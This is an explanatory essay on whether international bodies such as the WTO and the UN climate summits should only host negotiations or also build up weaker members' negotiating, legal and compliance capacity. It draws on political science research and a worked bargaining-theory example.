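# Should international bodies only host bargaining, or also build up their weaker members?

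## What is the difference between hosting bargaining and equalising capacity?

States set up international organisations to negotiate common rules and carry them out. The members are equal in law but very unequal in most other ways. In a trade body, for example, two members may each have one vote, but one keeps twenty people in the city where the body meets, including a lawyer who handles disputes and an economist who works only on farm tariffs. The other has a single diplomat, who also covers health, labour and human rights. The body can give both states the same papers and the same right to speak, and do nothing more. It can also spend some of its own money and staff time helping the single diplomat make more use of them.

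A body that provides only the papers and the right to speak keeps to the forum role. It supplies the place, procedures, records and staff for bargaining, and does not try to change members' relative strength. If it also helps the lone diplomat, it takes on a capacity-building role, using its money, staff or expertise to increase what weaker members can do. Trade, climate, ozone and nuclear bodies face this choice, as would any body that oversaw frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

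Real delegations show the same gap as the two imaginary ones. Around 2000, the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Geneva body that administers the main global trade rules, had more than 70 councils, committees and working parties. These could hold over 2,800 meetings a year, or roughly eleven every working day. Shaffer (2005) gives these figures in *Technical Assistance & Capacity Building* and notes that a significant number of WTO members had no representative in Geneva at all.

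### Forums and services

*The Anatomy of Influence* (Cox and Jacobson, 1973), a study of decision-making in eight bodies of the United Nations family, draws the classic distinction between forum and service organisations. A forum organisation gives states a framework for exchanging views and negotiating agreements, and the delegates do most of the work. A service organisation carries out activities itself and provides its members with services such as loans, training courses or statistics.

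Capacity building is one kind of service, aimed at what weaker members cannot do for themselves. A body that publishes the same weather data for everyone also provides a service, but it may do nothing in particular for its weaker members, and the strongest may benefit most from the data.

Most permanent international bodies both host negotiations and provide services to their members. The International Labour Organization hosts the negotiation of labour treaties and also sends experts to help governments with their labour laws. Hurd, in *Choices and Methods in the Study of International Organizations*, treats every such organisation as three things at once: a forum, an actor whose decisions can change states' situations, and a resource that states use for their own ends. His clearest examples of a pure forum are big UN conferences, such as the 1995 conference on women in Beijing, where the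 UN supplied experienced logistical support and need not have been a formal participant.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, shows how much can depend on the services an international body provides. In *From Forum Shopping to Forum Shaping*, Kranke (2017) studied an IMF archive file from August and September 1991, when the Fund and five other organisations all planned to send advisory missions to the republics of the Soviet Union. The memos are largely about who should lead on what. One official proposed lengthening the usual training course by a week "to rehearse the basic principles of a market economy". Soviet officials appear almost only as recipients, and Kranke concludes that they had something close to a take-it-or-leave-it choice. He admits that a single file of IMF papers gives a one-sided view. Still, the episode suggests that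 staff were deciding what help to offer rather than simply supplying what members requested.

### Which capacity, and how equal?

"Capacity" covers at least four abilities, and help with one may not improve the others. The same is true for a tenant dealing with a landlord.

Negotiating capacity is the people, knowledge and instructions from home that a state needs to follow a negotiation and influence it. The tenant has it if she can read the draft lease and knows, before talks begin, what rent she can afford. Legal capacity is the ability to invoke agreed rules against another member and to defend oneself under them. The tenant has it if she can take a dispute over a withheld deposit to a tribunal. Compliance capacity is the administrative, technical and financial ability to carry out what one has agreed to. If the lease obliges the tenant to maintain the boiler, she needs a plumber and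 the money to pay him.

Material capacity, by contrast, consists of the resources that make a state strong outside the negotiations, such as wealth, market size, technology or computing power. The tenant's savings are her material capacity. They matter even if she never mentions them, because they improve her outside option, which is what a party gets if the talks fail. The landlord knows that with savings she can walk away and rent elsewhere.

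Development loans and technology transfers address material capacity, but most of what international bodies call capacity building concerns the other three abilities. Teaching an official to read a tariff schedule, for example, does not enlarge her country's market. A body could therefore do such work very well without much changing the balance of power outside the negotiations.

Which abilities the help builds also affects whose purposes it serves. Shaffer lists four aims of WTO assistance that can overlap and conflict: freer trade, support for a country's own development strategy, implementation of WTO agreements, and a greater ability to take part in negotiating, interpreting and enforcing the rules. Help with implementation builds compliance capacity, while help with negotiation and enforcement builds negotiating and legal capacity, which a government may well use to resist a rule that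 another programme is teaching it to obey. In July 1998, the WTO and the World Intellectual Property Organization announced a joint initiative to help developing members comply with the WTO's agreement on intellectual property by a deadline of January 2000. Shaffer objects that intellectual property protection, especially in the form some richer countries wanted, was not a priority for the poor. A course on how to renegotiate that agreement would also have been called "capacity building", but it would have served a conflicting aim.

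"Equalise" can also mean several things. For the delegations of twenty and one, full equality would mean twenty people on each side. A sufficient minimum would mean as many people as the smaller state needs to follow the subjects that matter to it, perhaps four. A smaller gap could mean just one more diplomat, but the gap can be measured as a ratio or as a difference. If the small delegation grows from one to three while the large one grows from twenty to thirty, the ratio falls from 20:1 to 10:1, but the difference rises from 19 to 27.

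People who argue about equalising capacity often have different targets in mind. Full equality is the easiest to attack, since hardly anyone expects it. Shaffer thinks that most developing countries will never be able to follow and advance their interests in the WTO by acting alone, and he recommends that they pool their resources. A sufficient minimum looks more attainable, but somebody has to decide what level is sufficient, and that level rises whenever the members add another committee. Whether fairness requires equality or only a sufficient minimum is a moral question, separate from what a body can deliver.

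### Staff, votes and three words that people confuse

Both roles depend on a secretariat, the permanent staff who serve all of an international body's members. They schedule meetings, circulate and translate documents, keep the record, advise the chair on procedure and prepare background papers. *International Civil Servants* (2004), a chapter in a book on the staff of the WTO and its predecessor, argues that the secretariat plays an active part in promoting cooperation between governments, contrary to many observers' assumption that trade officials in particular have little power. At the IMF, according to Kranke, the board of member-state representatives most often merely approves proposals that staff have already worked out. A body that refuses to build anyone's capacity can therefore still have staff who affect the outcome of bargaining.

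Under one-state-one-vote, each member's vote counts the same, whatever its population or wealth. The UN General Assembly works this way, while votes at the IMF depend largely on each member's financial stake. Under consensus, a proposal passes without a vote if no member objects. At the WTO, only members present at the meeting can object, so absence counts as consent. The rule can also work in reverse. WTO members can reject a panel's ruling on a dispute only if none of them openly objects to doing so.

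Hurd points out that assemblies in which every member can speak tend to have few executive powers, or to require a high degree of consensus to use them. The UN General Assembly, for example, gives every state a vote but can mostly only make recommendations. Powerful states lose least by granting equal votes when those votes have little effect.

People arguing about what a secretariat may do for weaker members often treat impartiality, neutrality and legitimacy as the same thing. Impartiality means applying the same rules to every member, while neutrality means not taking a side between members in a negotiation or dispute. A judge who rules for one party is still impartial if she applied the same law to both. A training scheme open to every member below a published income level is also impartial. It is much less clear whether officials remain neutral when they coach one delegation for a negotiation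 with another, and the WTO's own staff have worried about this.

Legitimacy is a body's right to make rules or decisions, and perceived legitimacy is the belief that it has this right. The belief itself has effects. In 2003 the United States sought UN Security Council approval for its invasion of Iraq. Hurd reads this as a bet that other governments would see the invasion as more legitimate with the Council's backing than with the same support gathered from individual states. No survey of governments could settle whether such approval makes an action rightful.

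### From technical assistance to capacity building

Governments had long sent experts abroad, but in the late 1940s this became public policy. The UN set up its Expanded Programme of Technical Assistance in 1949. As Shaffer recounts, the assumption behind such work was that developing countries lacked certain skills that outsiders could supply. Cox and Jacobson found that the international bodies they studied had taken over some of the tasks that colonial systems used to perform.

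The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, by contrast, was a contract, and its members were officially "contracting parties". Governments had meant to place it under a full International Trade Organization, but that body never came into being, so GATT gradually acquired meetings and staff and became an organisation in practice. *Types of International Organization*, a guide by the Union of International Associations, lists it among the bodies named after their treaty. When Shaffer wrote, WTO members and staff still liked to speak of a "contract organisation", meaning one in which the members make the bargains and the secretariat services them.

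Developing countries found that this arrangement gave them little, since the largest traders struck the main tariff bargains with each other. They used their numbers in the UN instead, and in 1964 the General Assembly created the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) by resolution. *Policy-making in International Organizations* contrasts this route with founding a body by a new treaty. UNCTAD's first head was the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, a leading critic of the existing terms of trade. Its secretariat was openly more responsive to developing countries than GATT's, but UNCTAD could not bind anyone.

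UNCTAD brought about less change than its founders hoped, if Cox and Jacobson were right. They found Western states dominant in all eight organisations, with hardly any difference between UNCTAD and the IMF, and they described the powerful as "responsive to signals from the less powerful without abandoning the control of action". The finding is striking but calls for caution. The Finnish scholar Esko Antola, reviewing the book, objected that its method captured the results of influence but could not explain how influence worked. The finding also dates from less than a decade after UNCTAD was founded.

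In the mid-1960s, GATT's members added a provision that less-developed countries should not be expected to make contributions out of keeping with their development, financial and trade needs. Lighter obligations differ from capacity building because they reduce what a weak state has to do without making it stronger. Shaffer observes that, in practice, developing countries often got only extra time to comply.

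After a couple of decades, development specialists began to prefer "technical cooperation" to "technical assistance", and later added "capacity building", to stress that help works only if the recipients direct it and absorb it into their own institutions. The WTO, which replaced GATT as an organisation in 1995, adopted the practice quickly. It opened a fund for the least-developed countries in September 1995 and a joint programme with five other agencies in 1996. When its members launched a new round of negotiations at Doha in 2001, they devoted more of their declaration to capacity building than to any other subject. By 2003, annual funding for such projects had passed 30 million Swiss francs. But the purpose of the help seems to have changed less than its name. An audit of the 2003 plan found the secretariat largely answering one-off requests, and one developing-country representative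 told Shaffer that he expected better delivery and the same orientation.

### The case for each side

Defenders of the pure forum argue that powerful states have the best alternatives and will bring serious business only to a body whose staff they do not suspect of working for the other side. If those states take their business elsewhere, weaker members lose the one forum where they could speak, object and find allies. Giving a voice to states that were not great powers was the original motive for the General Assembly. Help also needs donors, who have their own preferences, and a secretariat that teaches members about the rules may end up promoting them. They conclude that the body should only host bargaining, which all its members accept, and leave support to development agencies, regional groups and independent advisers, which can help a weak delegation without asking it to rely on advice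 from the body running the negotiations.

Advocates of capacity building reply that a forum that only hosts bargaining already favours members with large delegations, because only they can keep up with the seventy committees and thousands of meetings that the members' own decisions create. A right to object does little for a state that has no delegate at the meeting or cannot tell what burden the text would place on it, and its silence is then poor evidence that it agreed. Outside help is patchy and reflects the helper's priorities, while the body's own staff know the rules best and answer to all the members. Besides being fairer, capacity building also benefits the strong members, because a state that understood what it signed and has the means to carry it out is more likely to do so.

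## Who gains when a body only hosts the bargaining?

A body that only hosts bargaining can still leave every member better off, because governments often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. The classic account of why they fail, and how institutions help, is *After Hegemony* (1984), by the American political scientist Robert Keohane. He asks why self-interested governments set up international regimes, which are shared principles, rules and procedures for a field such as trade, usually with an organisation at the centre.

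Keohane compares agreements between governments to used-car sales. The owner of a sound car cannot prove that it is sound, so buyers offer less than it is worth and the owner keeps it, even though a sale would have suited both sides. A dealer with a reputation to protect can make the sale possible, because buyers trust the dealer's word more than a stranger's. Keohane thinks governments miss agreements for much the same reasons, and that regimes can help as the dealer does.

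### How a forum helps states agree

A standing body helps governments in large part by lowering transaction costs, meaning the effort and expense of arranging, making and keeping an agreement. Governments would otherwise have to settle where to meet, who may attend and which rules apply each time they wanted a deal. A standing body lets them settle most of this once, so each further issue takes less work to handle than the one before.

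Keohane considers information even more important. A government will hesitate to sign even a good agreement if it suspects that the other side knows more. A secretariat can give all members the same unbiased information, and agreed standards let governments judge each other's past conduct.

A forum also makes it easier to link issues. Suppose a country would lose a little on fish but gain a lot on steel. If separate international bodies handle fish and steel, separate ministries at home probably do too, and the fisheries ministry will resist a bargain whose benefits go to somebody else. When one body covers both, the same negotiators can more easily trade one against the other.

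Finally, members of a permanent body know they will meet again. Game theorists study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated than if both did. If the same players meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, a cheat can expect punishment in later rounds, and cooperation becomes rational.

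This last benefit depends on the other player's willingness to retaliate. Keohane remarks that a player may gain by bullying "a saint or a patsy". He does not apply the remark to small states, but it seems to fit them, because a country that buys very little from the United States can hardly deter it by threatening to buy less.

None of this explains why states need a permanent organisation with staff, when they could write down some rules and meet occasionally. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, point to centralisation, which means that members run their common activities through one stable structure, and independence, which means that its staff have some freedom to act without asking members at every step. For example, a record of what was agreed is more useful if it comes from a central office that no single party controls. Abbott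 and Snidal accept that states use organisations for their own ends, and they examine power and the distribution of benefits as well as efficiency.

### Dividing the gains

Keohane explains the work of the economist Ronald Coase with an example that shows why efficiency and distribution need separate treatment. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing that a laundry hangs outdoors. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to enclose its yard. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can pay it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop. If the laundry has an enforceable right to compensation, the factory will spend the $10,000 itself. The soot stops in both cases, but which business pays depends on who holds the right.

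Coase's result requires clear legal rights, perfect information and bargaining without transaction costs. World politics meets none of these conditions, and Keohane defends regimes because they bring states somewhat closer to them. But even a regime that met them all would not settle who bears the burden of harmful behaviour. Keohane notes that national sovereignty in effect puts that burden on those who suffer the harm, as a right to pollute does. He also warns that regimes can serve narrow interests and need not increase global welfare.

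Nor does Coase's argument settle where between $10,000 and $20,000 the laundry's payment will fall. For questions like this, economists often use a weighted version of a bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. For two parties, A and B, it is:

- A's payoff = A's outside option + A's bargaining weight × surplus
- B's payoff = B's outside option + B's bargaining weight × surplus
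- Surplus = joint gain − A's outside option − B's outside option

A payoff is what a party ends up with. The joint gain is the total value of the agreement to both parties, minus any costs of making it work. A party's outside option is what it would get if the talks failed. The surplus is the joint gain minus the two outside options, and without a surplus the parties have no reason to agree. A party's bargaining weight is the fraction of the surplus it secures, so the two weights add up to 1. The weights represent whatever helps a party in the talks apart from its outside option, such as preparation, patience or control of the draft.

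The formula comes from choosing the division that maximizes a product. Let *g* be A's gain over its outside option, *w* A's weight and *S* the surplus, so that B gains *S* − *g*. The product is *g* to the power *w*, multiplied by (*S* − *g*) to the power 1 − *w*. It is largest when *w*/*g* = (1 − *w*)/(*S* − *g*), which gives *g* = *wS*. Nash's original version has equal weights. He showed that it follows from a few conditions, including that the parties waste nothing and that parties in identical positions get identical results.

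Suppose an agreement between a strong state A and a weak state B is worth 100 in total. Without it, A would get 40 and B would get 10, so the surplus is 50. If they divide the surplus in proportion to their bargaining weights, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, A gets 40 + 35 = 75 and B gets 10 + 15 = 25.

B has gained from a body that only hosted the talks. It has more than doubled what it had, while A has not quite doubled its own. The ratio between them has fallen from 4:1 to 3:1, but the difference has risen from 30 to 50. Both a defender and a critic of the pure forum could accurately cite this example to support their view.

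Now suppose that the body helps B in one of three ways.

| Situation | Joint gain after costs | Outside options (A, B) | Surplus | Weights (A, B) | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting only | 100 | 40, 10 | 50 | 0.7, 0.3 | 75 | 25 |
| Better negotiating capacity for B | 100 | 40, 10 | 50 | 0.5, 0.5 | 65 | 35 |
| Better outside option for B | 100 | 40, 25 | 35 | 0.7, 0.3 | 64.5 | 35.5 |
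| Better compliance capacity for B | 120 | 40, 10 | 70 | 0.7, 0.3 | 89 | 31 |

Improving B's negotiating capacity makes the weights equal and moves 10 from A to B. Improving B's outside option moves slightly more, even though B bargains no more skilfully than before. Both results ignore the cost of the aid. In the last row, the parties spend 10 on B's ability to carry out the agreement, which raises the joint gain to 130 and leaves 120 after the expense. Both parties do better. A would profit even if it paid the whole 10 before the talks, ending up with 86 while B gets 34.

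A strong member therefore has reason to fund compliance capacity and to resist the other two kinds of help. B prefers either of those two, at least while the aid is free to B, because it gains 10 or more from each and only 6 from shared spending on compliance. Strong members can therefore favour compliance aid without being generous or malicious. The WTO's 1998 initiative to help developing countries meet their intellectual property deadline fits this pattern, as does the fund through which richer countries paid poorer ones to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two cases do not prove the rule, and the donors may have had other motives.

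Legal capacity is harder to classify. If B cannot enforce the agreement, it may never receive the 25 it was promised. Legal capacity can also improve B's outside option in later talks, much as an enforceable right improves the laundry's position if the laundry can afford to sue. A strong state could therefore have mixed feelings about a partner's legal capacity, since a partner able to defend its rights may sign more readily but will also be harder to pressure.

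There is evidence that outside options matter in practice. In *The power of the "weak" and international organizations*, Snidal, Hale and colleagues (2024) describe how lending backed by China and by private investors changed African governments' negotiations with the World Bank. Because they could borrow elsewhere, these governments obtained more money for their own priorities and more discretion over disputed policies, without needing anyone to train their negotiators.

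The formula has serious limits as a description of real talks. It assumes that both parties know what the agreement is worth and always reach it, whereas Keohane's subject is why governments fail to. It also treats the gain as something that can be split like money, and it covers only two parties. With more, Keohane notes, there may be no stable agreement, because at least one member of any coalition could do better in another. Nobody can directly observe a delegation's weight, and moving a state from 0.3 to 0.5 would probably take much more than a training course. The example is useful for showing what each kind of help changes, but its numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates.

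### How can everyone consent to an unequal deal?

Every WTO member can block a decision, which should protect weaker members. In the example, B would not sign for less than 10, so its right to refuse guarantees it that much but nothing above it. Even this protection fails if A can make refusing more painful for B.

Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines how consensus worked in practice at GATT and the WTO, where members could bargain under the same procedure either by the rules or by power. Bargaining by the rules leaves nobody worse off and spreads the benefits roughly evenly. When members bargain by power, strong states use pressure and inducements from outside the rules, "invisibly weighting" a process in which everyone is formally equal. The result favours the strong and may leave some members worse off than before.

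Steinberg finds both law-based and power-based bargaining in the large negotiating rounds that produced most trade law. Members used law-based bargaining to launch a round, when they were agreeing on what to discuss, and power-based bargaining to close it, when the text became binding. In between, the European Community and the United States dominated agenda setting, and everyone involved knew how the round was likely to end.

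A state may freely sign a deal that leaves it worse off than before if refusing would leave it worse off still. Suppose that A can credibly threaten to close its market, without any loss to itself, so that B's outside option falls from 10 to −20. The surplus rises to 80. With the same bargaining weights, A gets 96 and B gets 4, which is less than the 10 B had before anyone proposed a deal. B is still right to sign, because refusing would leave it with −20, and the record would show that no member objected.

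Something like this happened when the Uruguay Round ended in 1994. Many developing countries might have liked to keep the old GATT and turn down the new WTO, which had broader obligations in areas such as intellectual property. But the United States and the European Community joined the WTO and withdrew from the GATT, so any country that stayed in the old agreement would have lost its treaty rights in the world's two largest markets. Developing countries could no longer choose to keep the deal they already had. It is harder to say whether they ended up worse off overall, since they also received promises on textiles and agriculture and a stronger system for settling disputes.

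Powerful states can exert the same pressure between rounds. Snidal and colleagues report that large states have threatened to restrict access to their markets to stop weaker ones from bringing complaints at the WTO. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005), an article on the consensus practice, concludes more generally that members are not equally able to maintain a veto. It suggests continuing to seek consensus while making clear to members that a vote could follow.

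Steinberg argues that powerful states kept the consensus rule because it produces information they can use in setting the agenda. If any member can object, drafters need to find out what each member wants and how much it will put up with. Keohane counts this same sharing of information among the benefits of regimes. Both writers can be right, because the information helps everyone reach agreement but is most useful to those who write the drafts.

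Steinberg calls consensus at GATT and the WTO "organized hypocrisy" because it lets members profess sovereign equality while living with unequal power. That may be a little harsh, since even in his account the consensus rule gives weaker states some benefit during the launch of a round, and strong states have to work to get around it.

His evidence also comes from a period when two trading powers could largely decide how a round ended. The later Doha Round has never concluded as a whole, and large developing countries were among those who refused the terms on offer. The power to close a deal evidently depends on who holds the big markets at the time. The weakest members did not necessarily gain from the deadlock, since failed talks leave every member with its outside option, and theirs are the worst.

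### The case for hosting only

People who think a body should only host bargaining can accept all of this, and may even regret it. They argue that a body that tried to change the balance of power among its members would drive away the strong ones, produce agreements that do not last and take on work it was never meant to do.

The worry about losing strong states has some historical basis. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) describe how powerful Western states grew tired of being outvoted by developing states, found international bureaucracies rigid and expensive, and turned to alternatives. Under George W. Bush, the United States formed "coalitions of the willing" to use force in Iraq and to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The preference for alternatives was bipartisan. Keohane similarly argues that shared research fails if strong states stay away, because weak states have much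 to gain from it but little to contribute.

But the grievance in these cases was about votes and bureaucracy. A majority can impose a decision that a strong state dislikes, while a better-prepared delegation under consensus can only ask for more. In the worked example, A still gets 65 when the bargaining is more equal and only 40 if it leaves, so it has good reason to complain but none to leave.

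Suppose A could get 70 from a rival club of its friends. The surplus in the original body then falls to 20, and A gets 84 at the old weights or 80 at equal ones, so A now loses only 4 if B's negotiating capacity improves. The better A's alternatives are, the less it can lose from such help, as long as the terms can adjust. A strong state is more likely to leave a body where the terms can't adjust, for instance because fixed voting rules keep producing results worse than the rival club's. Strong states leaving is therefore a real danger for bodies that decide by majority, but much less of one for those that decide by consensus. Governments also sometimes leave in anger or for domestic reasons, which no bargaining formula will capture.

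The argument about durability is that a state will not keep an agreement that gives it less than its power could obtain. Strong states do break rules that become too burdensome. On 15 August 1971, the United States unilaterally broke with the Bretton Woods arrangements, the postwar system of managed exchange rates. But Keohane points out that it had followed rules that limited its freedom for some years before that, and that the organisations at the centre of the trade and monetary regimes outlived the American dominance that had created them.

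He explains this by how hard it is to build a regime. Once one exists, governments may prefer even an imperfect one to the risk of having none. If so, agreements can last even when they no longer match the distribution of power. They need to be able to, because an agreement that always matched it would have to be rewritten whenever a large economy grew or shrank.

An agreement can also fail because the weaker party cannot carry it out. Keohane uses "irresponsibility" for commitments that a government makes in good faith and then cannot keep when conditions worsen. A text that perfectly reflects A's power is worth little to A if B lacks the inspectors or the money to apply it. The hosting-only position seems weakest to me here, although a defender can reply that A can pay for the inspectors itself, outside the body.

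GATT was close to a pure forum for much of its long life, but its survival does not settle whether international bodies should only host bargaining. Keohane warns that showing what an institution does well cannot establish that another would have done worse. A GATT that had trained its weaker members from the start might have lasted just as long.

A body with a narrow mandate costs less, and its members can more easily check what the staff are doing. These are real attractions, given the complaints about bureaucracy that Daugirdas and Linos describe. Members also avoid arguing over how much help is enough and who deserves it.

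Limiting the staff's role does not keep the agenda narrow, however. If each extra issue is easier to add than the last, and a wider range of issues makes trades easier to find, a successful forum will tend to take on more issues, as Keohane expects. Each addition gives small delegations more to keep up with. Members who want the body only to host bargaining would therefore have to limit the issues they add as well as what the secretariat does, even though the efficiency argument for a forum favours adding more.

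### When would a strong state accept a more equal table?

Strong states have less reason to resist if better negotiating capacity also makes the agreement more valuable. With equal weights, A gets its original 75 once the joint gain reaches 120. A better-prepared B might raise the joint gain by knowing its own interests well enough to propose trades A had not thought of, or by noticing before signing that a clause could never work in its territory. Whether this would add the full 20 is an empirical question, and the answer will vary by subject. If the parties are dividing a fixed quota of fish, more skill for B mostly means less fish for A.

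A strong state may also fear that there will be no agreement. As Keohane explains, "outsiders" are reluctant to make agreements with "insiders" whom they expect to exploit what they know. Suppose that B might refuse to sign at the unequal table out of this distrust, but would certainly sign at the equal one. A would get a sure 65 at the equal table, but at the unequal one it would get 75 if B signs and 40 if B refuses. A should prefer the equal table if the chance of refusal is above two in seven, or about 29 per cent. That threshold is high when A can do without B, since B's refusal is then a small risk or no great loss. It is easier to reach when A needs a particular partner, such as a country through which dangerous goods pass.

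A state that expects its lead to shrink may also give up something now for rules that will still bind others when it is weaker. But it has to believe that the rules will last, and its leaders have to care about years when they will probably be out of office.

Finally, weaker states can sometimes win a concession by making the alternative worse for stronger states. Snidal and colleagues describe how developing countries threatened to create a new development fund within the UN, where each state has one vote. The threat spurred the creation of the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries on easy terms. Poor countries gained a new source of money, but in an institution where votes broadly follow economic size.

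## Do equal rights give weaker members equal influence?

In the worked example, the weaker state had a smaller bargaining weight, but it attended the talks and knew what it wanted. Many real delegations are absent, unsure what they want, or both. Equal rules give every member the same right to speak, propose and object. Researchers can check who uses those rights, but it is harder to establish whether using them changes the agreement, and there is much less evidence on that.

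### Who uses the right to speak?

In a 2013 book, the political scientist Diana Panke studied how much differences in size still affect negotiations in the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote. She later compared how often each state spoke in 520 negotiations across many international bodies, taking up to four a year from each body. All the members had the same formal right to speak. Some bodies even limit how often a delegate can speak. At the International Labour Organization's annual conference, a delegate generally needs special permission to speak twice on the same motion.

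Some states used these equal rights far more than others. The most active states were powerful, had interests in many subjects and took part widely in international life, which she measured by the number of treaties they had ratified. States also spoke more in smaller organisations. The states least likely to benefit were small, had no regional group to support them and had governments that struggled to work out national positions. She concludes that equal rules can make up for real differences between states only to a limited extent.

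Preparation at home matters because diplomats speak for their governments and need to know their positions. Diplomats at the UN have reported that instructions from their capitals sometimes come late or not at all. One described waiting days for a decision because the minister was busy with many other issues, while the discussion went ahead. Committees have usually settled many of the issues by the time a full conference meets, so a diplomat who receives instructions late may have little left to influence. Small states can avoid this problem. Singapore and Luxembourg have effective governments that instruct their diplomats in time, and both speak a good deal for their size.

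A state may also stay silent because it cares little about the subject, or because someone else is speaking for it. A diplomat from a seven-person mission said that climate change was the country's priority and that Sudan was not its concern. Uruguay spoke more in the General Assembly than its size would suggest, partly because it was speaking for Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. A count of speeches therefore may not show whose interests a speaker was defending. Even so, the seven-person mission may have ignored Sudan because it had too few staff to cover both subjects, as a mission of seventy could.

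### How many delegates are enough?

The UN publishes attendance lists for its annual climate summits, known as COPs, which allow a different test. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler compared the lists for the eight summits from 2015 to 2023 in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* (2025). The average delegation had 61 members, up from six or seven in the late 1990s.

Klöck and her co-authors ask only for a sufficient opportunity to influence decisions, not the equal opportunity that Tomlinson's theory of procedural justice requires. They take this to mean about 15 delegates. They think a delegation of that size can follow all the meetings relevant to it, go to some side events, talk to campaigners and the press, and get some rest.

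Klöck and colleagues set their threshold by judgement and admit that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In an earlier survey of negotiators from small island states, 41 per cent thought their country should send four or five delegates, and another 34.5 per cent said six to ten. A negotiator from one of the least developed countries put the minimum at ten, while observers had seen delegations of around 17 seriously stretched. The threshold is well above what most of the island negotiators asked for, but that survey appeared in 2011 and the summits have grown since.

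On average over the eight summits, 31 parties fell below 15. As many as 105, more than half of the total, sent 15 people or fewer at least once, and 12 missed at least one summit altogether. The number of small delegations also changed a lot from one summit to another. It was about 35 in Paris in 2015 and about 70 in Marrakesh a year later, but only 16 at COP28 in Dubai in 2023. (The paper's counts for 2017 to 2019 contradict each other.)

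The fall to 16 may be due more to the overall growth of the summits than to rapid progress. India listed 35 people in 2019 and 808 in Dubai in 2023. Rwanda went from 11 in 2017 to 191 in Dubai, and it is unlikely that the 180 extra people were all climate negotiators. Delegation lists include security guards, logistics staff, campaigners and company representatives, some of them from fossil fuel firms. Counting names also gives a newcomer the same weight as someone who has attended for twenty years.

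Summit headcounts can also overstate a country's presence in the negotiations, because much of the technical work takes place between summits, at smaller interim sessions in Bonn. Klöck and Castro (2022), in *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations*, cite figures for Guinea, which had 398 delegates in Paris and two at the Bonn session that followed. Their own data cover 112 countries with populations of 11 million or less, from 1995 to 2019. On average, 27 of these countries sent nobody to an interim session, compared with 13 for a summit.

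Poverty only partly explains small delegations. Richer countries tend to send more people, but delegation size is more closely related to population (a rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match) than to income (0.38). The Democratic Republic of the Congo, a low-income country, averaged 298 delegates, while Liechtenstein averaged five. Tuvalu, with about 11,000 inhabitants, had 26. Governments that care about a subject will find people to send, so a small delegation can reflect low interest as well as limited resources.

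### What does a small delegation miss?

The size of a delegation matters largely because many meetings run at the same time. The climate talks have a formal rule against holding more than two meetings at once, but it excludes informal consultations, and organisers have far exceeded the limit. An observer at the 2014 summit counted at least 17 meetings in parallel, not including closed sessions and side events. A delegation of two could have followed only two of them, and even a delegation of the recommended 15 would have missed some.

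The WTO had the same problem earlier. Around 2000 it held thousands of meetings a year, so a mission in Geneva had to keep up year-round, whereas a climate delegation has to cope with a few exhausting weeks.

Climate negotiators also do more and more of their work in closed groups called "informal informals". Chairs arrange these haphazardly, often at the same time as other sessions. A delegate who is busy elsewhere may return to find that the text has changed, and will then have to persuade others to reopen a compromise they have just made.

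Exhaustion also puts small delegations at a disadvantage. The last session of the 2019 summit overran by more than 40 hours. Large delegations can take turns sitting through the night, but a delegation of two has to choose between sleeping and negotiating. Some delegates from poorer countries have to leave before the end to catch their flights home, so they lose their chance to object under consensus just as the text becomes final.

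Small delegations also struggle with the paperwork. A summit produces hundreds of pages of proposals and positions, and more arrive during the talks. Large delegations usually have a specialist or a team for each main item, but in a small one the same person covers several. Small states can therefore have more documents than they can read and still lack the inside information they need to work out which pages matter. Even if a forum gives every delegation the same papers, as Keohane's account of regimes implies it should, they may not be equally informed.

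### Does better participation bring better results?

Attending every meeting doesn't guarantee that a state gets what it wants, and a state could skip most meetings and still succeed. In EU law-making, the member states that intervened most tended to succeed least, according to an analysis published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2013). Governments may well speak up most when the talks are going against them.

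Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, measured results more directly. He took countries' positions on eight issues from interviews and official statements in 2009 and 2010. He then calculated how far each position was from the Cancún Agreements, a set of climate decisions that governments adopted in December 2010, and adjusted for how much each country cared about the issue. Countries with larger economies did better, as did those more vulnerable to climate change. Extreme positions and a large share of world emissions were associated with less success. Delegation size and negotiating skill, which Weiler had also expected to help, are not among the factors he names as most important.

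This is one interim agreement, and closeness to the final text is an imperfect measure of influence, because a country that asks for what everyone else already wants will score well without persuading anybody. Weiler accepts that luck plays a part, but thinks luck is unlikely to explain high scores across several issues.

Delegates' own opinions are also hard to interpret. In 2018 and 2019, nearly 1,000 delegates to 49 international organisations answered a survey question on whether they usually saw their country's position reflected in the final outcome. The average score was 3.58 out of 5. Delegates were more satisfied if they put in more work, had more freedom in how to negotiate, or belonged to smaller organisations. The link between satisfaction and their country's economic power was positive but not consistently significant. Delegates from South Sudan gave the highest possible score,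 while Americans averaged 3.76. This does not show that South Sudan gets its way more often than the United States, because a delegate who expects little, or follows only the few subjects where agreement is easy, may well be satisfied.

The survey complicates the point about instructions from home. Freedom to respond helps a delegate more when talks depend on legal or technical arguments than when governments trade threats and concessions. In that kind of bargaining, a delegate whose government has ruled out concessions can credibly say so. The problem for small states is having no instructions, which leaves their delegates with neither the freedom to respond nor a firm position.

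There are also clear cases of small states being very influential, in the EU, at UN conferences and in the negotiations that set up the International Criminal Court. They tend to succeed when they concentrate on a few issues, build expertise in them and start persuading others early. *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024) adds that small states often make good chairs and mediators, because others find them less threatening. Namibia, with about 2.5 million people, was one of two states that steered the negotiation of the UN's Pact for the Future in 2024. But chairing gives a state influence over the process, and a chair who pushed national demands would soon lose the trust the role depends on. The 2024 report was also a joint project with Singapore, which has an interest in showing that small states matter.

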